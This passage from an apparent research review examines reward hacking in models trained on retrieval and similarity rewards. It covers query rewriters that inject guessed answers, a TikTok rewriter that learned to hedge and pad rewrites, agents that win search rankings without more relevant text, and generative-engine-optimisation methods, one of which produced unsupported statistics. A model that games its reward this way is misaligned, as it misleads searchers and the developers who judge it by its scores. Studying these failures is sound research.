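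Injection also helps least when the model doesn't already know the evidence, which is when a search is most needed. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studied prompted models that write a short passage about a claim and add it to the query. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, BM25 alone had a Recall@5 of 31.0%. Adding passages by GPT-4o-mini raised it to 36.4%. Recall was 40.5% for claims where the passage contained a sentence that the correct evidence supported. For the rest it was 23.8%, lower than for BM25 alone.

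Yoon and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by repeating what the model has already learned. But the 31.0% figure covers all claims, and the claims that GPT-4o-mini had learned nothing about are probably obscure and hard to find with any query. So their result shows where the gains are concentrated, but it doesn't show that a wrong passage makes a search worse than no passage.

The more serious worry is that a search can only confirm the model's guess. In Natural Questions, the accepted answer to a question about who is currently the longest-serving Supreme Court justice is Anthony Kennedy, who retired in 2018. A policy that learns to add Kennedy's name to the query earns a higher reward in training. In a current collection, the same query would favour pages about Kennedy over pages that name the right person. Jiang and colleagues' rates count only guesses that match an accepted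 answer, so they can't show how often this might happen. The number of wrong guesses would be more informative.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how a wrong starting guess affects search. They built fictional collections of 19 to 29 documents and let language models search them, either with no suggestion or with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The wrong suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points. The share of runs in which the search returned any document supporting the right answer also fell, by 41 points. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) similarly describes a confirmation bias in how language models select evidence, as distinct from how they interpret it.

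The effect varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points of accuracy even though it found the opposing evidence as often as before, so the problem was how it used the evidence. Claude Opus 5 lost no accuracy. The results show that a wrong guess can keep a search from finding the documents that would correct it, but they are only indirect evidence about DeepRetrieval because the guesses came from users rather than from a rewriter trained on retrieval scores.

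Answer injection is therefore a real gain when the guess is right and the passage supports it, but it is exploitation when the score rises only because a passage contains the right string. Jiang and colleagues' results don't show how much of the gain comes from each. Either way, a high score on TriviaQA is weak evidence that a policy will search well for facts it hasn't learned.

Developers have tried several ways to limit the risk. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QREF*, instruct their rewriter not to add answers that the search agent hasn't already worked out. But a model may learn to break a rule in its prompt during training if doing so raises the reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) builds the rule into the reward by multiplying the retrieval score by a check for unfaithful rewrites. *Rethinking On-policy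 Optimization for Query Augmentation* (2025) lets the policy write a whole passage but keeps the original query next to it, so the user's own words still affect the search. For fact-checking, Wang and colleagues suggest in their prompt turning a claim into a neutral question. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" becomes "What is the location of the Eiffel Tower?", which can retrieve evidence for or against the claim.

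### Hedging in TikTok's video search

Wen and colleagues' rewriter is meant to infer what a user wants from their query and the last video they watched. For example, someone who searches for "apple" after watching a phone review probably wants phones, not fruit. During a pilot, the rewriter learned to hedge by adding clauses that named several possible intents. The "apple" query, for instance, might become "apple phone review, apple laptop, apple store".

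No correct rewrites exist for this task, so the reward depends on how the rewrite scores three sets of videos. TikTok's own relevance model gives each video a score between 0 and 1 for the rewrite. $S_{\text{pos}}$ is the average over videos that users often click, weighted by their click rates. $S_{\text{neg}}$ is a similar average over videos that users saw but mostly ignored, and $S_{\text{rand}}$ is the average over five random videos. The reward is

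$$r_{\text{base}} = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}} \cdot \left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

with limits at 0.05 and 20.

This reward compares good results with bad ones, so it resists the score inflation that Zhang and colleagues found with a plain similarity reward in GRAPE. If the three averages are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.03, for example, the reward is 1.38. If generic phrases added 0.10 to each average, the reward would fall to 1.25. Doubling all three averages instead would raise it by only 7%.

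The comparison didn't prevent hedging from raising the reward because hedging didn't affect all videos equally. According to Wen and colleagues, the relevance model gives slightly higher scores to texts that share words with a video, and the clicked videos typically covered more intents than the ignored ones. Naming more intents therefore raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ and left $S_{\text{neg}}$ almost unchanged. In the example above, an increase in $S_{\text{pos}}$ from 0.40 to 0.42 would raise the reward by about 6%. A comparison cancels only what the good and bad results have in common, and here they differed in how many intents they covered, which had little to do with what the particular user wanted. The ellipses in Pang and colleagues' translation experiment caused errors in a metric in much the same way. A reward based on rank would probably have had the same weakness, since hedging moved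 the clicked videos ahead of the ignored ones.

A second flaw let the rewrites grow longer. The system cut every rewrite off at 30 tokens before the relevance model scored it, so text past the limit was neither rewarded nor penalized. This is more accurately a missing penalty than part of the reward hacking, which is how Wen and colleagues describe it.

### The penalty and its test

Wen and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by two factors:

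$$r = r_{\text{base}} \cdot \min\left(\frac{25}{L}, 1\right)^{0.05} \cdot 0.98^{c}$$

Here $L$ is the rewrite's length in tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the system cut it off at the length limit and 0 otherwise. The first factor penalizes rewrites longer than 25 tokens, and the second penalizes rewrites that were cut off. Together they reduce the reward for a cut-off rewrite by only 2.9%.

A penalty this small can still matter because of how the policy learns. For each query, training normally pairs the two highest-reward rewrites out of 30 with the two lowest, giving up to four pairs. It then makes the better rewrite in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. If many rewrites have nearly equal rewards, a 2.9% difference can determine which ones are reinforced, and the effect accumulates over many queries.

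To test the penalty, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without, and evaluated both on the following week.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites cut off at the limit | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Full reward $r$ | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| $S_{\text{pos}}$ | 0.374 | 0.394 |
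| $S_{\text{pos}}/S_{\text{rand}}$ | 11.38 | 11.83 |

The rewrites became 17% shorter, and the share that hit the limit fell from 82% to 38%. All three reward measures also rose, but the paper's full reward includes the penalty for overlong rewrites, so it rises automatically when fewer rewrites are overlong. The drop in overlong rewrites would by itself raise the full reward by about 1.3%, which is nearly the whole increase. The base reward, which compares clicked with ignored videos, probably barely changed.

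The rise in $S_{\text{pos}}$ doesn't have this problem, since that average excludes the penalty. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the explanation for the hedging, because if naming extra intents raises $S_{\text{pos}}$, shorter rewrites with less hedging should have a lower average. Perhaps the rewrites had grown so long that further clauses no longer helped. The comparison shows that the penalty controls length without visibly reducing relevance, but it doesn't confirm why the policy had become verbose.

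It also remains unclear how much the hedging hurt users. Wen and colleagues report that, in live tests of the whole system, users clicked more and changed their queries less often, but they don't report a live test comparing versions with and without hedging. The reward rose while the rewrites became less specific, which suggests exploitation, but there is no independent measure to confirm or rule it out.

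Another of their experiments comes closer to a clear case of reward exploitation. The reward normally excludes the clicked videos with the highest scores for sexual or sensitive content. When they removed this filter, the reward rose modestly, but the rate of safety flags in the live system increased by 0.5%.

### Deciding which models to deploy

Wen and colleagues discovered the hedging while the reward measures were still improving, using a monitor that tracked the length of the rewrites and how often they hit the limit. They now retrain the model every week, and an automatic promotion gate compares the new version with the old one on the following week's searches. The new version replaces the old one only if it improves on all three reward measures in the table and keeps four stability measures within set bounds. Two of these are the mean length of the rewrites and the share cut off. The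 other two track how predictable the model's word choices are, which can reveal that its writing is becoming repetitive or incoherent.

Over five months, the gate promoted 16 of 20 candidates. It held back one because the main reward had fallen and three because of the stability measures alone. Wen and colleagues say a gate based only on rewards would have promoted those three. The problem with them may have been ordinary variation between training runs rather than reward hacking, since their reward measures had barely moved and the problem didn't return the following week. The pilot is stronger evidence for watching more than the reward.

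The gate can catch only changes that affect its seven measures. Its length checks work because hedging happened to make the rewrites longer. A policy that learned to name three intents in 20 tokens would incur no penalty and pass both length checks, and its reward measures might well improve.

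## Models trained to write documents that rank well

A model that writes documents changes what other people find. Whether this helps searchers depends largely on who owns the documents. A company searching its own files wants every query to return the right file, but a web publisher wants its own page to come first.

### An owner improving its own index

*Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* presents DocOpt, a method for someone who controls a whole document collection. A language model rewrites every document once, before indexing, so searches don't become slower. The researchers tested it on code search, where a model with 4 billion parameters rewrote code snippets, and on search over PDF pages, where a 2-billion-parameter model that also reads images described each page in words. The collection's owner can use the rewrites only for matching and show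 searchers the original documents.

DocOpt's reward depends on how nDCG@5 changes when a rewrite $\tilde d$ replaces the document's current version, measured on two sets of queries. $Q^+$ contains queries that the document answers and $Q^-$ contains queries that it doesn't. The reward is

$$r(\tilde d) = \frac{1}{|Q^+|}\sum_{q \in Q^+} \Delta\text{nDCG@}5(q) \;+\; \frac{1}{|Q^-|}\sum_{q \in Q^-} \Delta\text{nDCG@}5(q)$$

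where $\Delta$ is the change that the rewrite causes. The second sum discourages the policy from turning its document into a hub. Suppose each set holds one query. If the rewrite lifts the document from rank 2 to rank 1 for the query it answers, the first term is +0.37. If it also jumps to the top for the other query and pushes the correct document there from rank 1 to rank 2, the second term is −0.37 and the reward is 0. Without the second sum, the policy would earn the full 0.37.

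With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, DocOpt raised average nDCG@5 over both tasks from 58.35 to 67.94 (on a scale of 0 to 100). OpenAI's larger encoder, which costs 6.5 times as much, reached 66.15 with the original documents. Much of DocOpt's gain came from rewriting alone, since documents rewritten by the same models before training scored 64.23. Training added the other 3.71 points. In one example, the trained model added plain-English comments to a Python function and changed the condition `b` to `b != 0`, and the function moved from rank 2 to rank 1. The overall gains reflect a real improvement in retrieval, because the test used new queries and the benchmarks' own relevance labels.

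Code and page images probably benefit so much because they share few words with people's questions. BM25's score on code rose from 15.23 to 58.20. Gains were smaller on a benchmark of more than 500,000 ordinary text documents. With OpenAI's small encoder, the average score there rose only from 16.47 to 16.70, and scores fell in four of seven subject areas.

In one code dataset, the original documents averaged 183 tokens, the untrained model's rewrites 382 and the trained policy's rewrites 346. With the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-4B, nDCG@5 was 61.2 for the originals, 61.1 for the untrained model's rewrites and 63.8 for the trained policy's. Doubling the length therefore didn't improve retrieval by itself, so padding alone doesn't explain the trained policy's gain. The paper's conclusion that the policy keeps the useful information is plausible, but average lengths can't establish it.

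It is less clear whether the rewrites also help other encoders. The table shows nDCG@5 on PDF pages for policies trained with one encoder and tested with four.

| Policy | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 4B | OpenAI small | OpenAI large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.53 | 56.25 | 53.33 | 57.03 |
| Trained with Qwen 0.6B | 57.35 | 57.65 | 52.19 | 57.74 |
| Trained with OpenAI small | 51.52 | 55.95 | 57.65 | 58.56 |

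Each policy gained more than four points with its own encoder and about 1.5 with the larger encoder from the same company. With encoders from a different company, training lowered the score in three of four cases. The policies apparently learned mostly how to suit one encoder. That doesn't hurt searchers as long as the owner keeps the encoder, and preparing a new policy cost about two dollars by the paper's estimate. But it complicates using a second encoder to detect exploitation, because here the score with the second encoder would often have fallen even though searchers using the first were finding more of what they needed.

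The owner also needs real queries with known answers. With Qwen 0.6B, training on queries invented by a language model raised the score only to 52.80, compared with 57.35 for labelled queries. With OpenAI's small encoder, the scores were 54.25 for invented queries and 57.65 for labelled ones.

### Comparing ranking and similarity rewards

The paper also reports shorter training runs that used query–document similarity as the reward, on three code datasets with OpenAI's small encoder. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two kinds of reward.

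| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | DS1000 | Average nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 93.6 | 84.0 | 47.8 | 75.1 |
| Similarity, relevant queries only | 94.5 | 84.8 | 49.1 | 76.1 |
| Similarity, with irrelevant queries | 93.1 | 84.8 | 51.3 | 76.4 |
| Ranking, relevant queries only | 92.9 | 84.2 | 50.9 | 76.0 |
| Ranking, with irrelevant queries | 94.9 | 84.8 | 52.1 | 77.3 |

The full ranking reward did best, but it beat the best similarity reward by only 0.9 points, and without irrelevant queries the two kinds of reward are practically tied. A second experiment suggests how much the scores vary by chance. With one, five and ten randomly chosen irrelevant queries per document, the average was 76.7, 76.1 and 76.6, with no obvious pattern. With irrelevant queries chosen to be hard to tell apart from relevant ones, it was 77.0, 77.3 and 77.1. If scores can vary by half a point by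 chance, a lead of 0.9 points is only weak evidence for ranking rewards.

The plain similarity reward improved retrieval in DocOpt, which is surprising because it lowered recall in GRAPE. One likely reason for the difference is that DocOpt's policy, unlike GRAPE's rewriter, is given its target.

### Rival publishers

A publisher, unlike an owner, usually loses nothing when one of its documents displaces a better one. Researchers study the resulting contest under the name competitive search. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to compete in it. In each game, five agents received the same short, relevant passage and edited it over 30 rounds, trying to rank first for one query. Between rounds, the agents learned how the documents ranked, but not the scores or the ranking function, which was the cosine similarity between the query's and document's embeddings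 from the encoder E5.

Instead of a numerical reward, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts. Five copies of an untrained model first played a practice game for each of 450 queries. From one round of each game, Mordo and colleagues took the document ranked first, $y_w$, and the one ranked last, $y_l$. With $x$ as the prompt, the loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

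Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting version, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant (0.1 in these runs). The loss falls when the policy makes the winning document more likely, relative to the losing one, than the starting version did. Mordo and colleagues used a weighted variant of this loss. The training used only about 450 comparisons from the ranker.

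The best agent trained this way, a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, ranked first in 60% of rounds against untrained agents built on other models, and in 75% against copies of its own untrained version. Chance would give 20%. Other models gained less from the same training. Against mixed opponents, Gemma won 34% of rounds and Qwen 33%, while Llama won 24%, no more than the best untrained agent in its games.

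Practice games helped the best agent keep winning in later rounds. Against mixed opponents, it won 68% of first rounds and 66% of last rounds. Another Mistral agent, trained without opponents and only on ranked variants of a single document, won 50% of first rounds but 22% of last rounds because the others had caught up.

When Mordo and colleagues changed the ranker, the agent trained with E5 won 27% of rounds under another version of E5, 28% under Contriever and 29% under BM25, losing about four fifths of its advantage over chance. An agent trained with Contriever kept much more of its advantage, winning between 44% and 58% of rounds under three rankers it hadn't trained with. It did best under BM25, which suggests that it had learned to use the query's words, since BM25 scores documents almost entirely on those words. Both agents transferred to other rankers better than the gibberish passages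 that attackers optimise against a single encoder.

### Did the winning documents serve the searcher?

Three crowd workers judged whether each document from the first and last rounds was relevant, and its grade is the number who said it was. In round 1, the trained agents averaged 2.73 and the untrained ones 1.83. (The paper reports the same averages for all three of its settings, although two differently trained agents took part, so the figures may contain an error.) Training to rank well seems at first to have produced more relevant text.

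By round 30, the agent's documents were about as relevant as its opponents' but still ranked higher. Against mixed opponents, the best agent's documents averaged 2.80 for relevance and an untrained opponent's averaged 2.77, yet the agent won the last round in 66% of games. Against copies of its untrained self, its relevance grade fell from 2.73 to 2.23, slightly below the opponent's 2.30, and it won the last round in 72% of games. The paper doesn't mark the fall as statistically significant, and a scale that ends at 3 can't separate good documents from excellent ones. Still, the later wins seem to come from raising the ranking score without making the documents more relevant.

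Mordo and colleagues also measured faithfulness, roughly the share of an edited document's sentences that another model judged to follow from the original. The trained agent was more faithful than the untrained one in most rounds. In a separate one-round test on documents from a student competition, the trained agent scored 0.408, the untrained one 0.350 and the students 0.788.

Training made the agent somewhat more faithful to the original text, which counts against the view that training a model to seek a high rank must degrade its writing. However, the untrained agent was also seeking a high rank, because its prompt told it to. Both agents still scored low on faithfulness. Their low scores don't necessarily mean that they wrote falsehoods, since a true sentence also counts as unfaithful if the original doesn't support it.

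Model size seems to matter more than training here. In the same test, a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters, not trained for this task, scored 0.936 for faithfulness, above the students. Its documents also moved up slightly further than those of the trained 8-billion-parameter agent, by 0.296 of the largest possible change in rank compared with 0.266. In this setting, a capable enough model could raise a document's rank while adding very little that the original didn't support.

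### Herding

Each document in a competition can be good while the collection gets worse. An obvious strategy for publishers who see only rankings is to imitate whichever document ranked first last time. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, summarise earlier research on this, most of which used students as publishers. Raifer and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that imitating the winner is common and leads to an equilibrium, a state in which no publisher gains by changing strategy alone. Goren and colleagues found that imitation makes publishers converge on the same content, which can reduce the amount of relevant material in the collection.

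*CSP* is a simulator in which language models replace the students. Documents in the simulated competitions became more alike over 30 rounds. With Gemma as the author, only about half of the five documents in a ranking were still unique at the end. The agents' documents also resembled one another more than the students' did, though the number of unique documents after seven rounds was nearly the same (3.6 to 3.75 out of four for the agents and 3.8 for the students). Some of the similarity comes from the design, because all agents in a competition ran on the same model and differed only in their assigned persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

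The quality of individual documents held up better than their variety. Crowd workers judged whether top-ranked documents were valid, stuffed with keywords or spam. An average of 2.3 to 2.7 out of three judges called the agents' documents valid, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for the students'. But the agents' documents were slightly less relevant. Telling the agents not to copy preserved more unique documents but seemed to lower quality and relevance, perhaps because the documents they would have copied were good.

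Most retrieval research assumes the probability ranking principle, which ranks documents by their probability of being relevant. This rule is sensible for a fixed collection. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland used game theory to prove that it can be suboptimal when authors respond to the ranking, because the rule itself leaves fewer topics covered in the long run.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people search for "jaguar"; 60 want the animal and 40 want the car. Two publishers each write one page and care only about ranking first. A page about the animal has a relevance probability of 0.6 and a page about the car 0.4, so the engine always puts the animal first and breaks ties at random. Writing about the animal gives each publisher a better chance of ranking first, whatever the other does. Both therefore write about the animal, and the 40 people who want the car find nothing, even though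 the engine has ranked the available pages perfectly. If the publishers wanted readers instead of first place, one would switch to the car, because the only page about the car would attract 40 readers, while two pages about the animal would attract 30 each.

A per-document reward can't measure this loss. In *RLRF*, an agent that writes the fifth near-copy of a good page gets the same reward for ranking first as one that covers something new. DocOpt's reward includes some of the effect on other searches, but only for the queries in its two sets.

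### Writing for AI answer engines

More people now read answers that language models write from web pages, with links to the sources. Those links bring few visitors. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source in it, while 15% clicked a result when there was no summary. Publishers therefore want the answer itself to mention them. Editing pages for this purpose is called generative engine optimisation, a term taken from *GEO* (2023).

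"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested simple edits to web pages, such as adding quotations, statistics or references, and measured how much of an AI-generated answer drew on the edited page. On Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, the best edits raised one measure of visibility by 22% and another by 37%. Keyword stuffing did poorly.

A larger test, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), found much smaller gains. It applied nine kinds of rewriting in six domains, from retail products to news, and measured how early the answer cited the page. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, only three of the 54 combinations of rewriting and domain gave a statistically significant improvement. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did. The largest average gain, from putting a summary at the top of retail product pages, was 0.36 places. Moving the unedited page to the front of the documents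 given to the model gained 2.77 places. In the debate domain, adding statistics moved the page's citation 0.80 places later.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in measurement. *GEO* mainly counted the words in an answer devoted to a page, and that count can rise without the page being cited earlier. They add that *GEO*'s results look weaker on measures that account for position, though this is hard to reconcile with the 22% gain on Perplexity, which was on such a measure. Both models they tested are now old.

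They also varied how many of the competing pages used the same rewriting method. The average gain shrank as more pages adopted it and approached zero when all did. This is expected if rewriting changes which pages get cited without making them more useful, since only one page can come first. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, rejects the popular claim that these methods raise visibility by 40%. It traces the figure to the best result on one metric in one configuration, and warns that tuning a page for the generated answer can make a search engine less likely to retrieve it.

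### Stronger methods on live pages

Newer methods learn from the engines' responses. One, AutoGEO, uses reinforcement learning to train a rewriter. Another, CORE, adds text to a page and revises that text based on the resulting ranking until the page rises. It optimises each page separately instead of training a policy, but uses much the same signal as *RLRF*.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, compared CORE and four other methods on web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six pages for the same product, one original and five rewritten. In the main test, where prices differed by at most 0.2%, CORE's page ranked first for 76.3% of brands in ChatGPT, 67.5% in Grok and 66.3% in Gemini, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Some of the researchers had also developed CORE. The ChatGPT result is the least surprising because CORE's last round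 of tuning used rankings from ChatGPT.

The lead depended heavily on the order in which the engine received the links. The table shows how often CORE's page ranked first when all prices were equal.

| Engine | Shuffled order | CORE's page last | CORE's page first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.5% | 73.8% | 93.8% |
| Grok | 65.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 82.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% |

If position alone explained the differences, the shuffled result should fall between the other two, as it does for ChatGPT. For Grok and Gemini, it is far above both. Something else must have changed between the runs, so the headline figures for these two engines are less certain than they look. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the pages as plain text, usually ranked CORE's version last, with an average rank of 5.56 out of six.

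The six products had identical specifications, so when CORE's page beat the original, a shopper gained at most a clearer description. The methods also rewrote each product's seven customer reviews, which an honest seller can't do. Kong and colleagues don't separate the effect of the reviews from that of the description.

Adding statistics, a method that had worked well in *GEO*, produced unsupported figures in all 80 descriptions, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". The prompt allowed hypothetical data. These pages still ranked better in ChatGPT than the originals, averaging 3.18 compared with 5.28. Only one of CORE's descriptions contained an unsupported figure, so a high rank didn't require false numbers. The check covered only numbers in the descriptions, not other claims or the reviews.

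Even this test leaves out retrieval, because the engines received the addresses of the pages. In practice, an engine first has to find a page among millions. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier studies, which fix the sources in advance and measure only the answer.

### Platform rules

A guide that Google (2026) announced in May describes optimising for AI search as "still SEO", the ordinary search engine optimisation that site owners already practise. According to Search Engine Journal, the guide says site owners can ignore special files for language models and inauthentic mentions of their brand. Google made its ban on manipulating AI-generated answers explicit in the same month, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes the ban as an application of existing rules rather than a new rule.

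Some tactics appear to have stopped working. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports on lists of the "best" products in which the publisher ranks its own brand first. Google's AI summaries now cite such lists 38% less, and the brands were missing from 83% of the AI answers that used their pages. If a publisher trained a model to earn citations, the model's reward could therefore rise while the answers recommended the publisher's competitors.

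## Models trained to match a reference text

Developers who train a model to write explanations, translations or headlines often have a good human-written example for each prompt. The simplest reward is how closely the model's text matches that reference. This setup involves no search or rival documents. The model normally can't see the reference while it writes, so it can raise its score only by learning what kinds of text tend to match.

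### Measuring the match

One option is to embed both texts whole and compare the two vectors. For an output $y$, a reference $y^*$ and an encoder $f$, the score is

$$s(y, y^*) = \cos(f(y), f(y^*))$$

BERTScore, a common metric for generated text, compares the texts token by token instead. An encoder gives every token its own vector, which also depends on the surrounding words, and each token is matched to the most similar token in the other text. If the reference's tokens have the unit-length vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the output's tokens have $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_n$, then

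$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\, x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall ($R$) measures how much of the reference the output covers. Precision ($P$) measures how much of the output has a counterpart in the reference. $F_1$ combines the two and is low if either is low.

Suppose the reference is "Take one tablet daily". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that identical words have a similarity of 1, the pairs daily/weekly, daily/day and tablet/pill have a similarity of 0.8, and every other word's best match has a similarity of 0.5.

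| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet weekly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Take one tablet daily or weekly | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Do not take one tablet daily | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Take one pill every day | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Only the last output is right, and it has the lowest F1. Under recall, a policy that doesn't know the dose does best by naming both, because extra words can't take away a match that the output already has. (With a real encoder they can weaken it slightly, since they change the context.)

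A copy of the reference would score 1.00, so if the answers in a GRPO group differed only in the dose, training would favour the correct dose. But here the wrong dose lowers the score by 0.05 and rewording lowers it by 0.14, so differences in phrasing can easily outweigh a serious error. Whole-text embeddings tolerate paraphrase better, but they have a similar weakness, because a changed number or an added "not" is a small part of a long text and may barely change its vector.

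### Explanations and Tibetan headlines

Despite these weaknesses, matching a reference has worked in several studies. In Pappone and colleagues' work on exam explanations, for example, an encoder-based reward did better than ROUGE. By their Elo ratings, the encoder-trained policy would beat the ROUGE-trained one in about 57% of comparisons and the baseline in about 62%. Adding ROUGE to the encoder reward lowered the rating by only 12 points, which is practically a tie.

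The gain was in the explanations rather than the accuracy of the answers. Policies trained with the encoder, with ROUGE or with a language-model judge all answered about 58% of the reasoning questions correctly, probably because all three also earned a separate reward for the right answer. The design also subtracts the similarity to an average embedding, which gives some protection against score inflation because fully generic text would earn a negative reward.

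Only language models judged the explanations, and they were not shown which policy had written each one. Such judges often give higher ratings to longer answers, so comparing explanations of equal length would make the result more convincing.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used a similar reward to teach a 4-billion-parameter model Tibetan. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples so that it could produce usable text, then trained it with GRPO. Their encoder had learned from pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences with the same meaning. The reward was 0 up to a threshold $\tau$, set at roughly the similarity that the model had already reached, and rose linearly above it:

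$$R_{\text{sim}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s(y,y^*)-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

An encoder that places translations close together may give a Chinese word in a Tibetan sentence nearly the same score as the Tibetan word. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second reward, a simple script check that gives 1 if the output is in one language and 0 if it mixes languages. They report that without the check the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Their comparison of rewards supports this only indirectly, because it doesn't include a run with the embedding reward alone. With a reward that combined embeddings and BLEU, removing the check lowered the average similarity to the references from 0.62 to 0.23.

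The table compares the resulting model with one that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on all the same data. The word-overlap scores are ROUGE-L for headlines and BLEU for translations, and GPT-5.2 judged which output was better.

| Task | Training | Word overlap | Similarity | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | Similarity reward | 0.253 | 0.640 | 51.2% |
| Headlines | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.310 | 0.650 | 35.1% |
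| Translation | Similarity reward | 0.452 | 0.716 | 33.5% |
| Translation | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.601 | 0.828 | 59.2% |

The similarity reward gave better results on headlines but clearly worse results on translation. An article can have many good headlines, so imitating one of them word for word is a poor way to learn to write them. This is less of a problem in translation, because a sentence has fewer good translations.

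Supervised fine-tuning also reached higher similarity than reinforcement learning on both tasks, even though only reinforcement learning used similarity as its reward. The reinforcement learning run made one pass over the data instead of three and used a learning rate 40 times smaller, so it may have changed the model too little for exploitation to appear. These smaller changes could also explain the advantage in the paper's title, that the model forgets less of what it already knew. After the translation training, the model trained with the similarity reward scored 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, and the fine-tuned model scored 41.8. Zhang and colleagues credit the reward as well as the limits on each update, but they didn't test a supervised run with equally small updates.

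### Training the encoder on quality ratings

An encoder can also learn directly which answers people consider good. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built PrefBERT, a scorer with 150 million parameters that reads the reference and the answer together. They trained it on 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of $(\hat{r}_i - r_i)^2$, where $r_i$ is the rescaled rating of an answer and $\hat{r}_i$ is PrefBERT's prediction. PrefBERT is closer to a small judge than to a similarity measure, because nothing in its training requires a good answer to resemble the reference.

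Li and colleagues then used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on open-ended prompts, such as questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They compared PrefBERT with BERTScore, ROUGE-L and a general 3-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers without a reference. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter policy. Four of the paper's authors supplied the human ratings without seeing which model wrote each answer.

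| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

Human raters scored the PrefBERT-trained policy highest. Its overall rating of 3.36, which makes its lead over the untrained model look small, must contain an error, because its ratings on the three datasets were all higher (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). Part of the lead may come from layout. The policy used structured formatting in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% before training, and the raters often said such answers were easier to read.

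The policy trained on the general reward model learned to write longer answers, which reached the length limit within 60 steps. GPT-4 rated this policy highest of all, but human raters put it well below the untrained model. As a second language model, GPT-4 was not an independent enough measure to reveal the problem.

### Rewards that rise with every extra item

Training on BERTScore did little for the larger policy and harmed the smaller one. GPT-4's average rating of the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, was 3.21 before training, 2.47 after training on BERTScore, 2.62 after training on ROUGE-L, and 3.74 after training on PrefBERT.

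The larger policy's BERTScore reward rose by about 0.25 during training. Li and colleagues call this change minimal and suspect that the signal was too weak to learn from. But 0.25 isn't obviously small for this metric, and the policy may instead have learned to raise the score without writing better answers. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, for example, it tended to give a stock definition of each one. Such definitions probably share many words with a typical reference.

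Two other studies found more blatant exploitation. Both computed their reward as recall or F1 over a set of items, which is the same arithmetic that BERTScore uses, though neither used an encoder.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer. When they rewarded only the pick, the model could guess right for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they tested but did not train, gave flawed critiques in 26% of the cases where it picked correctly. They therefore added a reward for critiques that resemble human ones. To score the resemblance, GPT-5-mini lists the main arguments in the model's critique and the human critique, then measures how well the two lists match.

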